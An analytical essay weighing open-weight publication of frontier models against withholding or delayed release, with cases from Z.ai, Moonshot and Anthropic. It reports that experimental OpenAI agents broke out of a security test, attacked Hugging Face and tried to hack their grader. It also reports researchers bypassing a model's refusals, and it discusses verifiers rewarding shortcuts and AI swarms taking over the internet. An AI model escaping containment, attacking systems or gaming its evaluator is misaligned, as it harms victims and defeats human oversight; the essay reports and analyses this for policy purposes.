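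But K3.1 Pro is too large for any laptop, and a state that buys Nvidia accelerators to run it now depends on American hardware instead of American models. It also depends on the developer for the next version. Z.ai has not yet published GLM-5.4, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold. A download does guarantee a fallback. For a hospital or ministry that has just lost its supplier, a model some months out of date is far better than none, and this seems to be the best-supported of the four arguments.

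### Tools for defenders

Microsoft and the other signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Z.ai offers a count of software flaws as evidence. Tang told analysts on 31 August that since GLM-5.2 the company and several Chinese security teams had found 2,436 distinct flaws in real code across 269 projects, and had rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity.

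These results are good evidence that GLM models can find many flaws, but weak evidence for publishing the weights, because Z.ai worked with chosen partners and could have given them private access. The number is also a count of flaws found, and software becomes safer only when someone writes a fix and users install it.

An incident at Hugging Face is more persuasive. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the company. When it asked closed models to help work out what the agents had done, its questions triggered their security filters, so it used an open model instead, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models*. Closed developers could meet much of this need by exempting vetted defenders from such filters, but the victim of an attack may not have applied for an exemption beforehand and may not have time to wait for one.

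Some of the argument for publishing is about wider access, which doesn't require downloadable weights. Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected users when Huang told Axios that it should make the model available to everyone "as a service". Many more defenders could then use Mythos, and Anthropic would keep the weights.

Publishing a model gives it to attackers on the same day as everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban but rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest here too, but some supporters of openness also report evidence of the risk. R Street acknowledges that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release,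 hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safety controls.

Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who compiled the adoption figures and have long campaigned for open models, spent part of an October podcast discussing whether they had been wrong about cybersecurity (Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). By then Anthropic had published a report on GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. The balance between attack and defence depends largely on how fast defenders can patch, and a hospital with three IT staff patches slowly no matter which model it has.

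### Inspection and repair

Someone who uses a model through an API sees only its answers. The developer can change the model without notice, and can close the account of a researcher whose questions look dangerous. With the weights, a researcher can record the activity in each layer as the model runs, alter it and observe the effect. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether a hidden behaviour appears, or repeat an old test on the same model years later.

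Some safety research depends on this access. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to try to correct ten known faults in language models, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the new weights to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test questions, and an additional benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

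For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults, and the agents' best methods outperformed those ideas on all seven. That comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods over many rounds while the humans submitted an idea once. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

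These experiments needed more than an ordinary chat service because every method changed the model's weights. Researchers inside a company can do similar work on closed models. In the same study, Chen and colleagues used an agent to train an early version of Opus 4.8, which approached the released model's scores on the ten faults with only about 2,400 examples. Few people outside Anthropic could repeat that part, but anyone with a suitable chip can repeat the experiments on the small open models, because both the weights and the code are public.

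Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders remove political censorship. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government or gave official answers, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer them. This benefits users, but the same access lets others remove a model's refusals to help with crimes.

The letter's comparison with open-source software has limits, because faults in a language model are harder to fix. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can point to the faulty lines and send the maintainers a correction, which reaches most users as an update. A language model has no such lines to correct, so somebody has to train the fault away and check that nothing else got worse. Copies already in circulation keep the fault unless their owners replace them.

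Weights also don't show how a model came to behave as it does. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that someone who wants to explain or verify an answer also needs the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Its example is Olmo, a model that the non-profit Ai2 published with all of these. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could not have done with GLM-5.3 or K3.

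Biderman has pursued this fuller kind of openness for years. In 2023, she and her colleagues released Pythia, a set of 16 models trained on the same public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints saved for each. Other researchers could then trace how an ability or a fault developed during training. The Chinese releases, by comparison, let people examine the finished models but not most of their training history.

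### How much depends on the newest weights

Much of the evidence above comes from models that were small, old or both. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Their longer runs used older models, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024 and Z.ai's GLM-4-32B from 2025. Gemma, which Ukraine chose, is a family of fairly small models. Most downloads are of models with under 10 billion parameters. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face already has two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. If Z.ai held back GLM-6.0's weights for a year, or published only a smaller version, these benefits would mostly remain.

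Before any of the current models existed, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open-sourcing has large benefits for most software and AI, but that for some highly capable models the risks might be extreme enough to outweigh them. Developers could then pursue the same goals by other means, such as giving outside researchers and auditors special access. Seger, whose argument about concentrated power is one of the best for publishing, has therefore also argued against publishing every model.

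Huang disagrees, and wrote when he shared the letter that "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". He is partly right, because last year's model is less help to a defender when the attacker has this month's. Some faults may also appear only in the most capable systems, so a study of a two-billion-parameter model would miss them. Price competition, too, works best when the open model is nearly as good as the closed one. These are reasons to keep delays short, and they become stronger as models improve faster.

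### Models that nobody fully designed

Tang wrote the memo seven weeks before Z.ai set out its plan for self-training, but the argument also applies to GLM-6.0. When engineers write training tasks by hand, somebody at the company can explain what each one was for. In Z.ai's pipeline, agents choose the tasks and write the verifiers. A verifier that rewards a shortcut could affect several generations of models before anyone at Z.ai noticed. A developer needs outside scrutiny more when it knows less about where its model's behaviour came from.

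In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, developed the same preference, although the numbers never mentioned owls. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models. A self-trained model may share a base model with the earlier generation that writes its training data, so inspectors could approve all of that data and still miss a trait passed on through it. Tests on the models themselves would be more likely to reveal the trait, and anyone could run them if Z.ai published each generation.

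With only the weights, outsiders could more easily discover that GLM-6.0 had inherited a fault than work out how. To trace the fault's origin, they would need the generated data, the verifiers and a record of which model produced what. The argument that nobody fully designed the system therefore supports publishing these records at least as much as publishing the weights. Z.ai could give investigators access to the records without giving everyone a working copy of the model.

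Z.ai could also give the weights to a few independent institutions, and it has promised to invite outside evaluators. But the company would decide whom to invite and what they could see. Publishing the weights would also let its competitors and harshest critics examine the model, and they have more reason to find problems.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a rule that falls between private evaluation and open weights. Amodei had suggested that a laboratory wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public be able to use the model for at least 90 days before the laboratory uses it to help build a successor. A paid service would satisfy this rule. Ordinary users would find many of the model's faults before they could be passed on to a successor, and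 the developer could still withdraw the model.

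## The case for withholding

The case for keeping some models closed starts from the fact that a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, as it could if it only sold access. The developer also loses the means to notice misuse and stop it, and a single capable attacker may be enough to cause the worst kinds of harm. On this view, developers should keep a model's weights private once it passes some level of ability, even if nearly everyone who wants them means well.

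Hardly anyone wants to withhold every model, so the level of ability matters. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said testing should show whether openness adds risk.

### A choice that nobody can reverse

Supporters of open weights accept that publication is permanent. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the American government to pay for more open models, but agrees that a downloaded model has no "kill switch".

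Because published weights can't be recalled, waiting can be the better choice even for a developer that thinks its model is probably safe. If Z.ai holds back GLM-6.0 and finds after three months that the model is harmless, it can still publish, and users get the model three months late. If it publishes at once and then finds a dangerous ability, it can do nothing about the copies people already have.

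This reasoning has limits. Waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to test the model or others use it to prepare. It also helps less as rivals catch up, because withholding a model prevents very little once another company has published an equally capable one. And being unable to recall a published model does no harm if the model itself is harmless. Few people would now want to recall DeepSeek's R1, for example, even if they could.

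### What a closed developer can still do

A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, close accounts, tighten its filters when it learns of a new trick, and replace a faulty version for all its users at once. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe describes how one criminal, out of the company's sight, could manage a team of AI agents that break into a network, stay hidden there and spread to other machines. Anthropic was able to document earlier campaigns of this kind because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open model on their own hardware, no AI company would have had the records.

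Companies that host very large models could do some of this monitoring, but they can't monitor attackers who run the models on private clusters, and the attackers who can afford to do that are the most dangerous.

### One attacker among many users

A small risk per person can become a large risk overall. If N people have a model and each has an independent probability p of using it for a serious attack, the probability of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. GLM-5.3 had 442,064 recorded downloads by early September. If each download had gone to a different person with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the probability of at least one attack would be about 36%. With ten times as many people, it would be about 99%.

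The numbers are only an illustration, since downloads don't accurately measure how many people use a model. A closed service also has millions of users, but its developer has some chance of stopping the attacker.

Society tolerates a few criminals among the users of most technologies, so the argument for withholding depends on a harm so great that even one case is too many. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. The balance is less clear in computer security, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. The argument is therefore strongest for biological weapons, but public alarm about Z.ai's models has mostly concerned hacking.

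### Where the argument rests on values

People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about how small a chance of a pandemic would justify denying a cheap, useful model to millions of people. Tests and experience can't settle that question, though they can show how much a model helps an attacker, how long its safeguards last and how quickly defenders respond.

They could also disagree about which irreversible outcome is worse. Konwinski fears that a few companies will decide who may work on advanced AI, which might be just as hard to undo as a release. Someone who trusts neither those companies nor their governments may reasonably accept more risk of misuse to avoid that outcome.

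### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Anthropic describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good.

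Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), all of whom work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Like Z.ai's own count, this number does not show how many of the flaws had been fixed before attackers had a comparable tool.

By Anthropic's estimate, attackers had to wait less than five months for a model with similar hacking abilities. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, found strong abilities of this kind, and treat the model as the end of the head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two more weeks because of its hacking skills. Amodei had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios' *AI race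 splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)), so the gap closed sooner than he expected.

The head start is even shorter when measured by bug-finding alone. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported on 1 July that GLM-5.2 already matched Mythos at finding bugs, and Z.ai had published that model in mid-June, little more than two months after Glasswing began. This measure probably understates the lead, because finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it. But some of the lead may never have existed, since Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos.

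Restricting access also left out people who would have used it well. Antirez, the creator of the database Redis, argued in July that volunteer maintainers of open-source software who are outside such a programme miss bugs they could have found, while determined attackers get capable models anyway. Z.ai similarly said when it launched GLM-5.3 that a few closed providers should not control advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

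Glasswing is still fair evidence that withholding can give defenders some time. A few months is enough for a company with a large security team to fix its browser or operating system, but it helps organisations that patch slowly much less.

### Beyond the reach of government

Once a model is published, neither its developer nor a government controls it. The directive that took Fable 5 offline in June would not have worked on GLM-5.2. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, since a large model can't run without them.

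Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further in a post on X after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that he thought a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" and called that future "a dystopian hellscape". He also described open models as "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI down. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert's commentary on the release, treats this as a point about money, because a developer earns less to fund its next model if any host can sell the current one cheaply.

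Ball personally supports open models, according to Interconnects, and was not calling for a ban on today's models. A person can accept the risk of the open models available now and still dread a world dominated by open models. Ball's employer earns its money from closed models.

Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, wants the slowdown that Ball warns about. Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026) proposes a law that would make companies publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, and argues that this would slow the race. It might, because the largest models would be harder to pay for. But the law would exempt internal models, so a company could keep its best model to itself and use it for research. And if a company sold a model with dangerous abilities, the law would force it to make those abilities available to everyone.

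### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei made a different argument for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and had tried to hack the system that graded them.

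Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

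On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for something similar. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, as Willison reports. In November Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

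These proposals govern how fast companies build models, so a company could follow all of them and still publish its weights. They support withholding only with the added assumption that a slowdown works as long as the few companies able to build such models observe it, but fails if anyone can download a model and continue developing it.

### When the model can do AI research

That premise is much more plausible for a self-trained model. If GLM-6.0 can do as much of the training work as Z.ai hopes, anyone with the weights and enough hardware could run hundreds of copies to do the same work. A laboratory could gain the equivalent of a research staff it could never have hired, even if it employed nobody to work on safety. If Z.ai offered the model only as a paid service, it could at least limit or refuse this use.

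When rivals improve faster, a careful developer has less time for safety work. It can delay a new model only while it is ahead, because after that a less careful company will offer the same abilities anyway. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Anthropic has separately argued that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and on the copying of models. That would be much longer than Glasswing's head start.

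Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that even two years would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. That would probably require an international agreement. If that is right, withholding weights can't provide enough time by itself. Withholding could still make an agreement easier to enforce, because governments would have fewer laboratories to watch.

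Faults are also harder to contain in a model that is used to train others. If Z.ai discovered that one of its verifiers had rewarded cheating, it could retrain GLM-6.0 and replace it on its own service. But other laboratories might already have used the published version to write training data and grade their models, and those models could keep the fault after Z.ai had fixed its own.

danielms's objection that laboratories behind the frontier have too few chips for this also applies here. danielms considers recursive self-improvement the biggest current danger from AI and wants governments to stop frontier development, but says this doesn't require banning open weights.

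### Theft, accidents and disobedience

Weights kept private can still be stolen, since they are files and a thief needs to copy them only once. In most cases a theft would do less harm than publication, because only one group would gain the model, but defenders might not know that the group had it.

Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic told the US Senate in June that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it (Quartz (2026)). Amodei says distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. If so, selling access to a closed model partly defeats the purpose of withholding its weights.

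The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for advocates of closed models. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the attacker was an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a security test. Nobody had published its weights. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. Withholding weights does not prevent accidents inside the company that holds them, and its only benefit in such cases is that one operator can shut the agents down.

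The practical objection is that a ban would not stop people who ignore it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Hedlin adds that Chinese models would spread further if America stopped publishing. Amodei accepts part of this objection, saying that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not stop criminals, and that safety testing would have to be global and include China's government.

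The objection is weaker if Z.ai itself makes the decision. Very few organisations can train a model like GLM-6.0, and if the others near the frontier also withheld their models, there would be nothing comparable to download. But a company that held back alone would delay the danger only until a competitor released a comparable model, and would lose customers to that competitor.

### Anthropic's interest

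Cheap open models threaten Anthropic's business. One investor told Axios in July that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, with the other 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Two of the measures in Amodei's July statement, keeping powerful chips from China and stopping distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

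Amodei denies a commercial motive and says that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". His testing rule would also apply to Anthropic. Published weights can't be recalled, whatever Anthropic's interests are, but those interests matter when somebody has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. A seller of closed models has a reason to set the threshold for danger low, just as Z.ai has a reason to set it high. antirez would let neither decide and proposes a joint safety organisation of experts from around the world, recognised by the governments of the countries where frontier companies work.

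## The case for publishing under conditions

Besides publishing a model immediately or keeping it closed for good, a developer can publish the weights later or publish a version that lacks some dangerous skill. In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after looking for misuse and finding no strong evidence of it. In a staged release like this, the developer can still stop at each stage before taking a step that it can't reverse.

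Two Chinese developers set conditions for themselves in 2026 because of concerns about hacking. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What the conditions are for

Testing before publication can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still act on it. The training plan doesn't reliably predict what the tests will find. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks to make it better at finding flaws, Axios reported, but according to Z.ai's model card for *GLM 5.3*, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in one generation. Z.ai had not aimed for that jump, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an analysis by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

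A head start gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the model, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Glasswing has no date for giving everyone else the model. If a head start ends in publication, the volunteer maintainers who, as antirez observed, were excluded from Glasswing also get the model, though later.

A developer that removes a dangerous skill from a model can in principle publish the model at once and still give users nearly everything they want. But the removal also hinders defenders. Baptista and Chen note that defensive researchers, as a standard part of their work, turn a flaw into a working attack to show that the flaw is real.

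A developer can also wait to publish a model until closed models are clearly ahead. Defenders who pay for a closed model will then have used something better for months before attackers can download the weaker one. Chinese open models already trail by months, because their developers haven't caught up, not because they chose to wait. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of tests. If Chinese developers do catch up, the lag will last only if they choose to delay publication.

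### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

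Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. Subscribers to its programming service, which started at $18 a month, could use GLM-5.3 from the launch. Z.ai screened their requests, monitored the model's work and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. It reserved the most sensitive security functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. It also offered defenders help, including audits of selected open-source projects and OpenVuln, a tool that searches code for flaws. Wagner described the plan as a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics", which treats openness as an advantage.

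It is much less clear what Z.ai tested during the two weeks. The company called the evaluation comprehensive, and DeepLearning.AI reports that vetted security partners took part. Z.ai did not name its launch partners when it announced the model, and the model card gives no results from the assessment. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, names partners in earlier work, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They had used GLM models to find the software flaws that Z.ai announced at launch. That work tested other people's software, so it doesn't show whether the model refuses to help a criminal, or how easily somebody could get around the refusals.

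Sources disagree about the release date. The Italian IT company noze (2026) says the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. IT Home reported on 29 August that Z.ai had opened the download the previous evening. The later date is probably right, since it comes from Z.ai's own announcement, and noze may have used the date Z.ai created the page. A release on 28 August would mean the delay lasted exactly fourteen days.

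The licence had changed by then, but the security review it now requires applies only to very large companies that sell access to the model. These companies already have security teams and know who their customers are. Z.ai decides what the review covers. A small host with no monitoring doesn't need a review, and neither does someone running the model privately. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out under the plain MIT licence.

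There is little sign that the model itself changed. The card published with the weights gives the same scores as the August announcement, 84.5% for finding flaws on a test called CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench, so Z.ai does not seem to have reduced the model's abilities. It may have strengthened the refusals, but they were still weak. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. The download did not include Z.ai's request filters or its list of verified users. The company acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people changed or used the published model.

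### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different approach in October. Constantin reported that the company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot also trained a version that included the material and published a comparison of the two. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls this account frank and unusual for a product launch.

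On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. The cut therefore removed about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3, and the released version still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3.

The true effect could be smaller or larger than that, because the test seems to be short. Moonshot's percentages all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, with 19 solved by the uncut version, 17 by the released one and 7 by K3. If the test did have 21 tasks, the cut made a difference of two tasks, and two training runs on identical material could easily differ by that much. The rise from 7 to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

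That rise also suggests why removing data has a limited effect. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so the cut could not remove anything K3 had already learned about hacking. Exploits are also software, so a model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, testing an idea and trying again after a failure will get better at writing exploits too, even if nobody shows it one. Z.ai's surprise at GLM-5.3 fits this explanation less well, because Z.ai had included security tasks on purpose.

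However, Moonshot's stated aim was modest, and by its own figures it succeeded. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model already available to download, scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut K3.1 Pro would have set a new high for open models, which the released version did not do. The conclusion that Moonshot succeeded is fragile too, because on a 21-task test the released version would be one task behind DeepSeek's model and the uncut version one task ahead.

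As of early December, nobody outside Moonshot appears to have published a test of the cut. Anyone with enough hardware can now measure the released model's hacking ability, but only Moonshot has the uncut version needed to measure the cut's effect. In October, buyers of the paid service could not be sure they were using the same model Moonshot would later publish. People who have the weights can also try to train back in whatever the cut removed.

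A developer of self-trained models would find it harder to make such a cut. Moonshot could leave out material it recognised as being about cyberattacks. But in Z.ai's pipeline, agents choose much of the work that becomes training tasks, and a model may learn a good deal about breaking into a network service from a task about repairing one. Z.ai would have to examine what a model could learn from thousands of environments, or have another model do it.

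### How long a repair takes

Two weeks is a very short time to repair software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, has long given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Hospitals and others that patch slowly then need more time to install the fix.

Finding flaws with AI can also create a backlog of reports to check before repairs begin. In an example from Noze, people manually checked 759 crashes, each a possible flaw, and confirmed nine flaws. Maintainers who received hundreds of such reports in the second half of August would have spent much of the delay working out which were real.

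Supporters of the delay can fairly answer that the head start was longer than two weeks. Z.ai's partners had been finding flaws with GLM models since June, and some defenders had used Mythos since April. Compared with a lag of six or seven months behind closed models, an extra two weeks matters little. Supporters can add that Z.ai described the delay as time for testing and hardening, and never promised that everyone would have patched their software by the end of it.

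But two weeks is short for testing as well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights came out, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. It found, among other things, that the model's safeguards allowed it to help AI agents develop exploits. So Z.ai had known about this weakness since July, and Anthropic's results suggest that the company had not fixed it properly in GLM-5.3.

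The larger problem is that Z.ai named the end date before the assessment began. If testers had found something serious on the twelfth day, the company would have had to break a public promise or publish anyway. Z.ai has given no date for GLM-5.4, so it can act on a bad result without breaking a promise, but it could also keep the model closed for commercial reasons and cite safety. A developer could avoid both problems by announcing in advance which results would allow publication, for example that makers have fixed most of the serious flaws its partners reported and that outside testers can't easily get past the model's refusals.

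### Who checks the developer

Neither company gave outsiders a way to verify its main claim before publication. Z.ai did not publish the results of its assessment, and Maier pointed out in October that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights were out. Both companies had a commercial interest in appearing careful, but that is no reason to think they lied. Moonshot's figures are not especially flattering, since they show how much hacking ability remained.

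The main outside tests of GLM-5.3 came after publication, when a bad result could no longer delay it. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. A month later, the security company Irregular reported that the model had carried out complex attacks in simulations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

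Governments can be quicker, as they were with Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. When a developer opens a paid service some weeks before releasing the weights, outsiders can test the model in the meantime, even if the developer doesn't invite them to.

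Testing through a service can't fully show what people could do with the weights, because testers can't fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Z.ai could give a few institutions the weights early, under a confidentiality agreement, but would probably hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an American agency. A Chinese institute could do the testing more easily, though American critics might not believe its results.

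### When a rival publishes first

Rivals' releases limit what delaying or withholding a model can achieve. During Z.ai's two-week delay, the weights of Kimi K3 were already public. By Z.ai's figures, K3 scored 80.0% at finding flaws, close to GLM-5.3's 84.5%, but only 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 54.4%. The delay therefore made little difference to anyone looking for flaws, but quite a lot to anyone trying to turn them into attacks.

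Moonshot's condition already depends on what its rivals publish. A developer that promises only not to exceed the best open model can publish as soon as a competitor has gone further, and can argue that it has added little to what attackers had. But this lets the least careful developer set the limit for everyone. After DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash raised the limit, Moonshot could publish a model with more than twice K3's success rate at exploiting flaws and still stay below it.

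The closed companies doubt that a temporary restriction is enough. Three days after the GLM-5.3 launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and this requirement has no end date. Supporters of a delay can answer that attackers will get comparable abilities within months anyway, so the realistic aim is to have defences ready by then.

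They can also point out that waiting costs a developer less than it seems. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 throughout the two weeks while no other host was running it. A longer delay would have extended that advantage, although some customers want to run a model on their own machines and might have chosen K3 instead. While only a handful of companies can make models at this level, they could agree on a minimum delay without giving up much income. The agreement would be harder to keep if one of them needed attention more than revenue, as DeepSeek did when it published R1 and became famous within a week.

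## How much danger one more open release adds

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, criminals could already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and they had been breaking into networks for decades without AI. Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the danger a release adds to what already exists. It is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm with only what people already have. Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

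Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing models and tools create a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack costing $10 billion. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new open model raises the chance to 2.2%, the expected harm becomes $220 million, so the marginal risk is $20 million a year. The marginal risk would be negative if the model helped defenders more than attackers. If the chance fell from 2% to 1.9%, for example, publishing the model would reduce the expected harm by $10 million a year.

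In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge open models by how much risk they add compared with existing technology, and that most research on misuse had not made this comparison. A chatbot that drafts fraudulent emails, for example, adds little risk if criminals can already find good templates with a web search.

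### Six small increases

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds little. Suppose six developers publish in turn, and each release raises the yearly chance of the $10 billion attack by a tenth of its previous level. The chance rises from 2% to 2.2% after the first release and to about 3.54% after the sixth. A rule that allows any release adding less than 15% to the risk would permit all six, even though together they raise expected harm by 77%, from $200 million to about $354 million a year.

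The sixth developer could truthfully say that holding back its model would have prevented only $32 million of the $154 million increase, and each of the other five could have said something similar.

Some releases add more danger than others. A model weaker than those already public adds almost nothing, and defenders may have fixed old flaws before the next model arrives. But risk can still build up unnoticed if every developer measures only the increase over the latest release and nobody tracks the total.

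### The choice of baseline

People can agree on what a model does and still disagree about its marginal risk because they compare it with different baselines. Moonshot uses the best open models as its baseline, which makes sense for a company deciding alone, since it can't withdraw its rivals' models.

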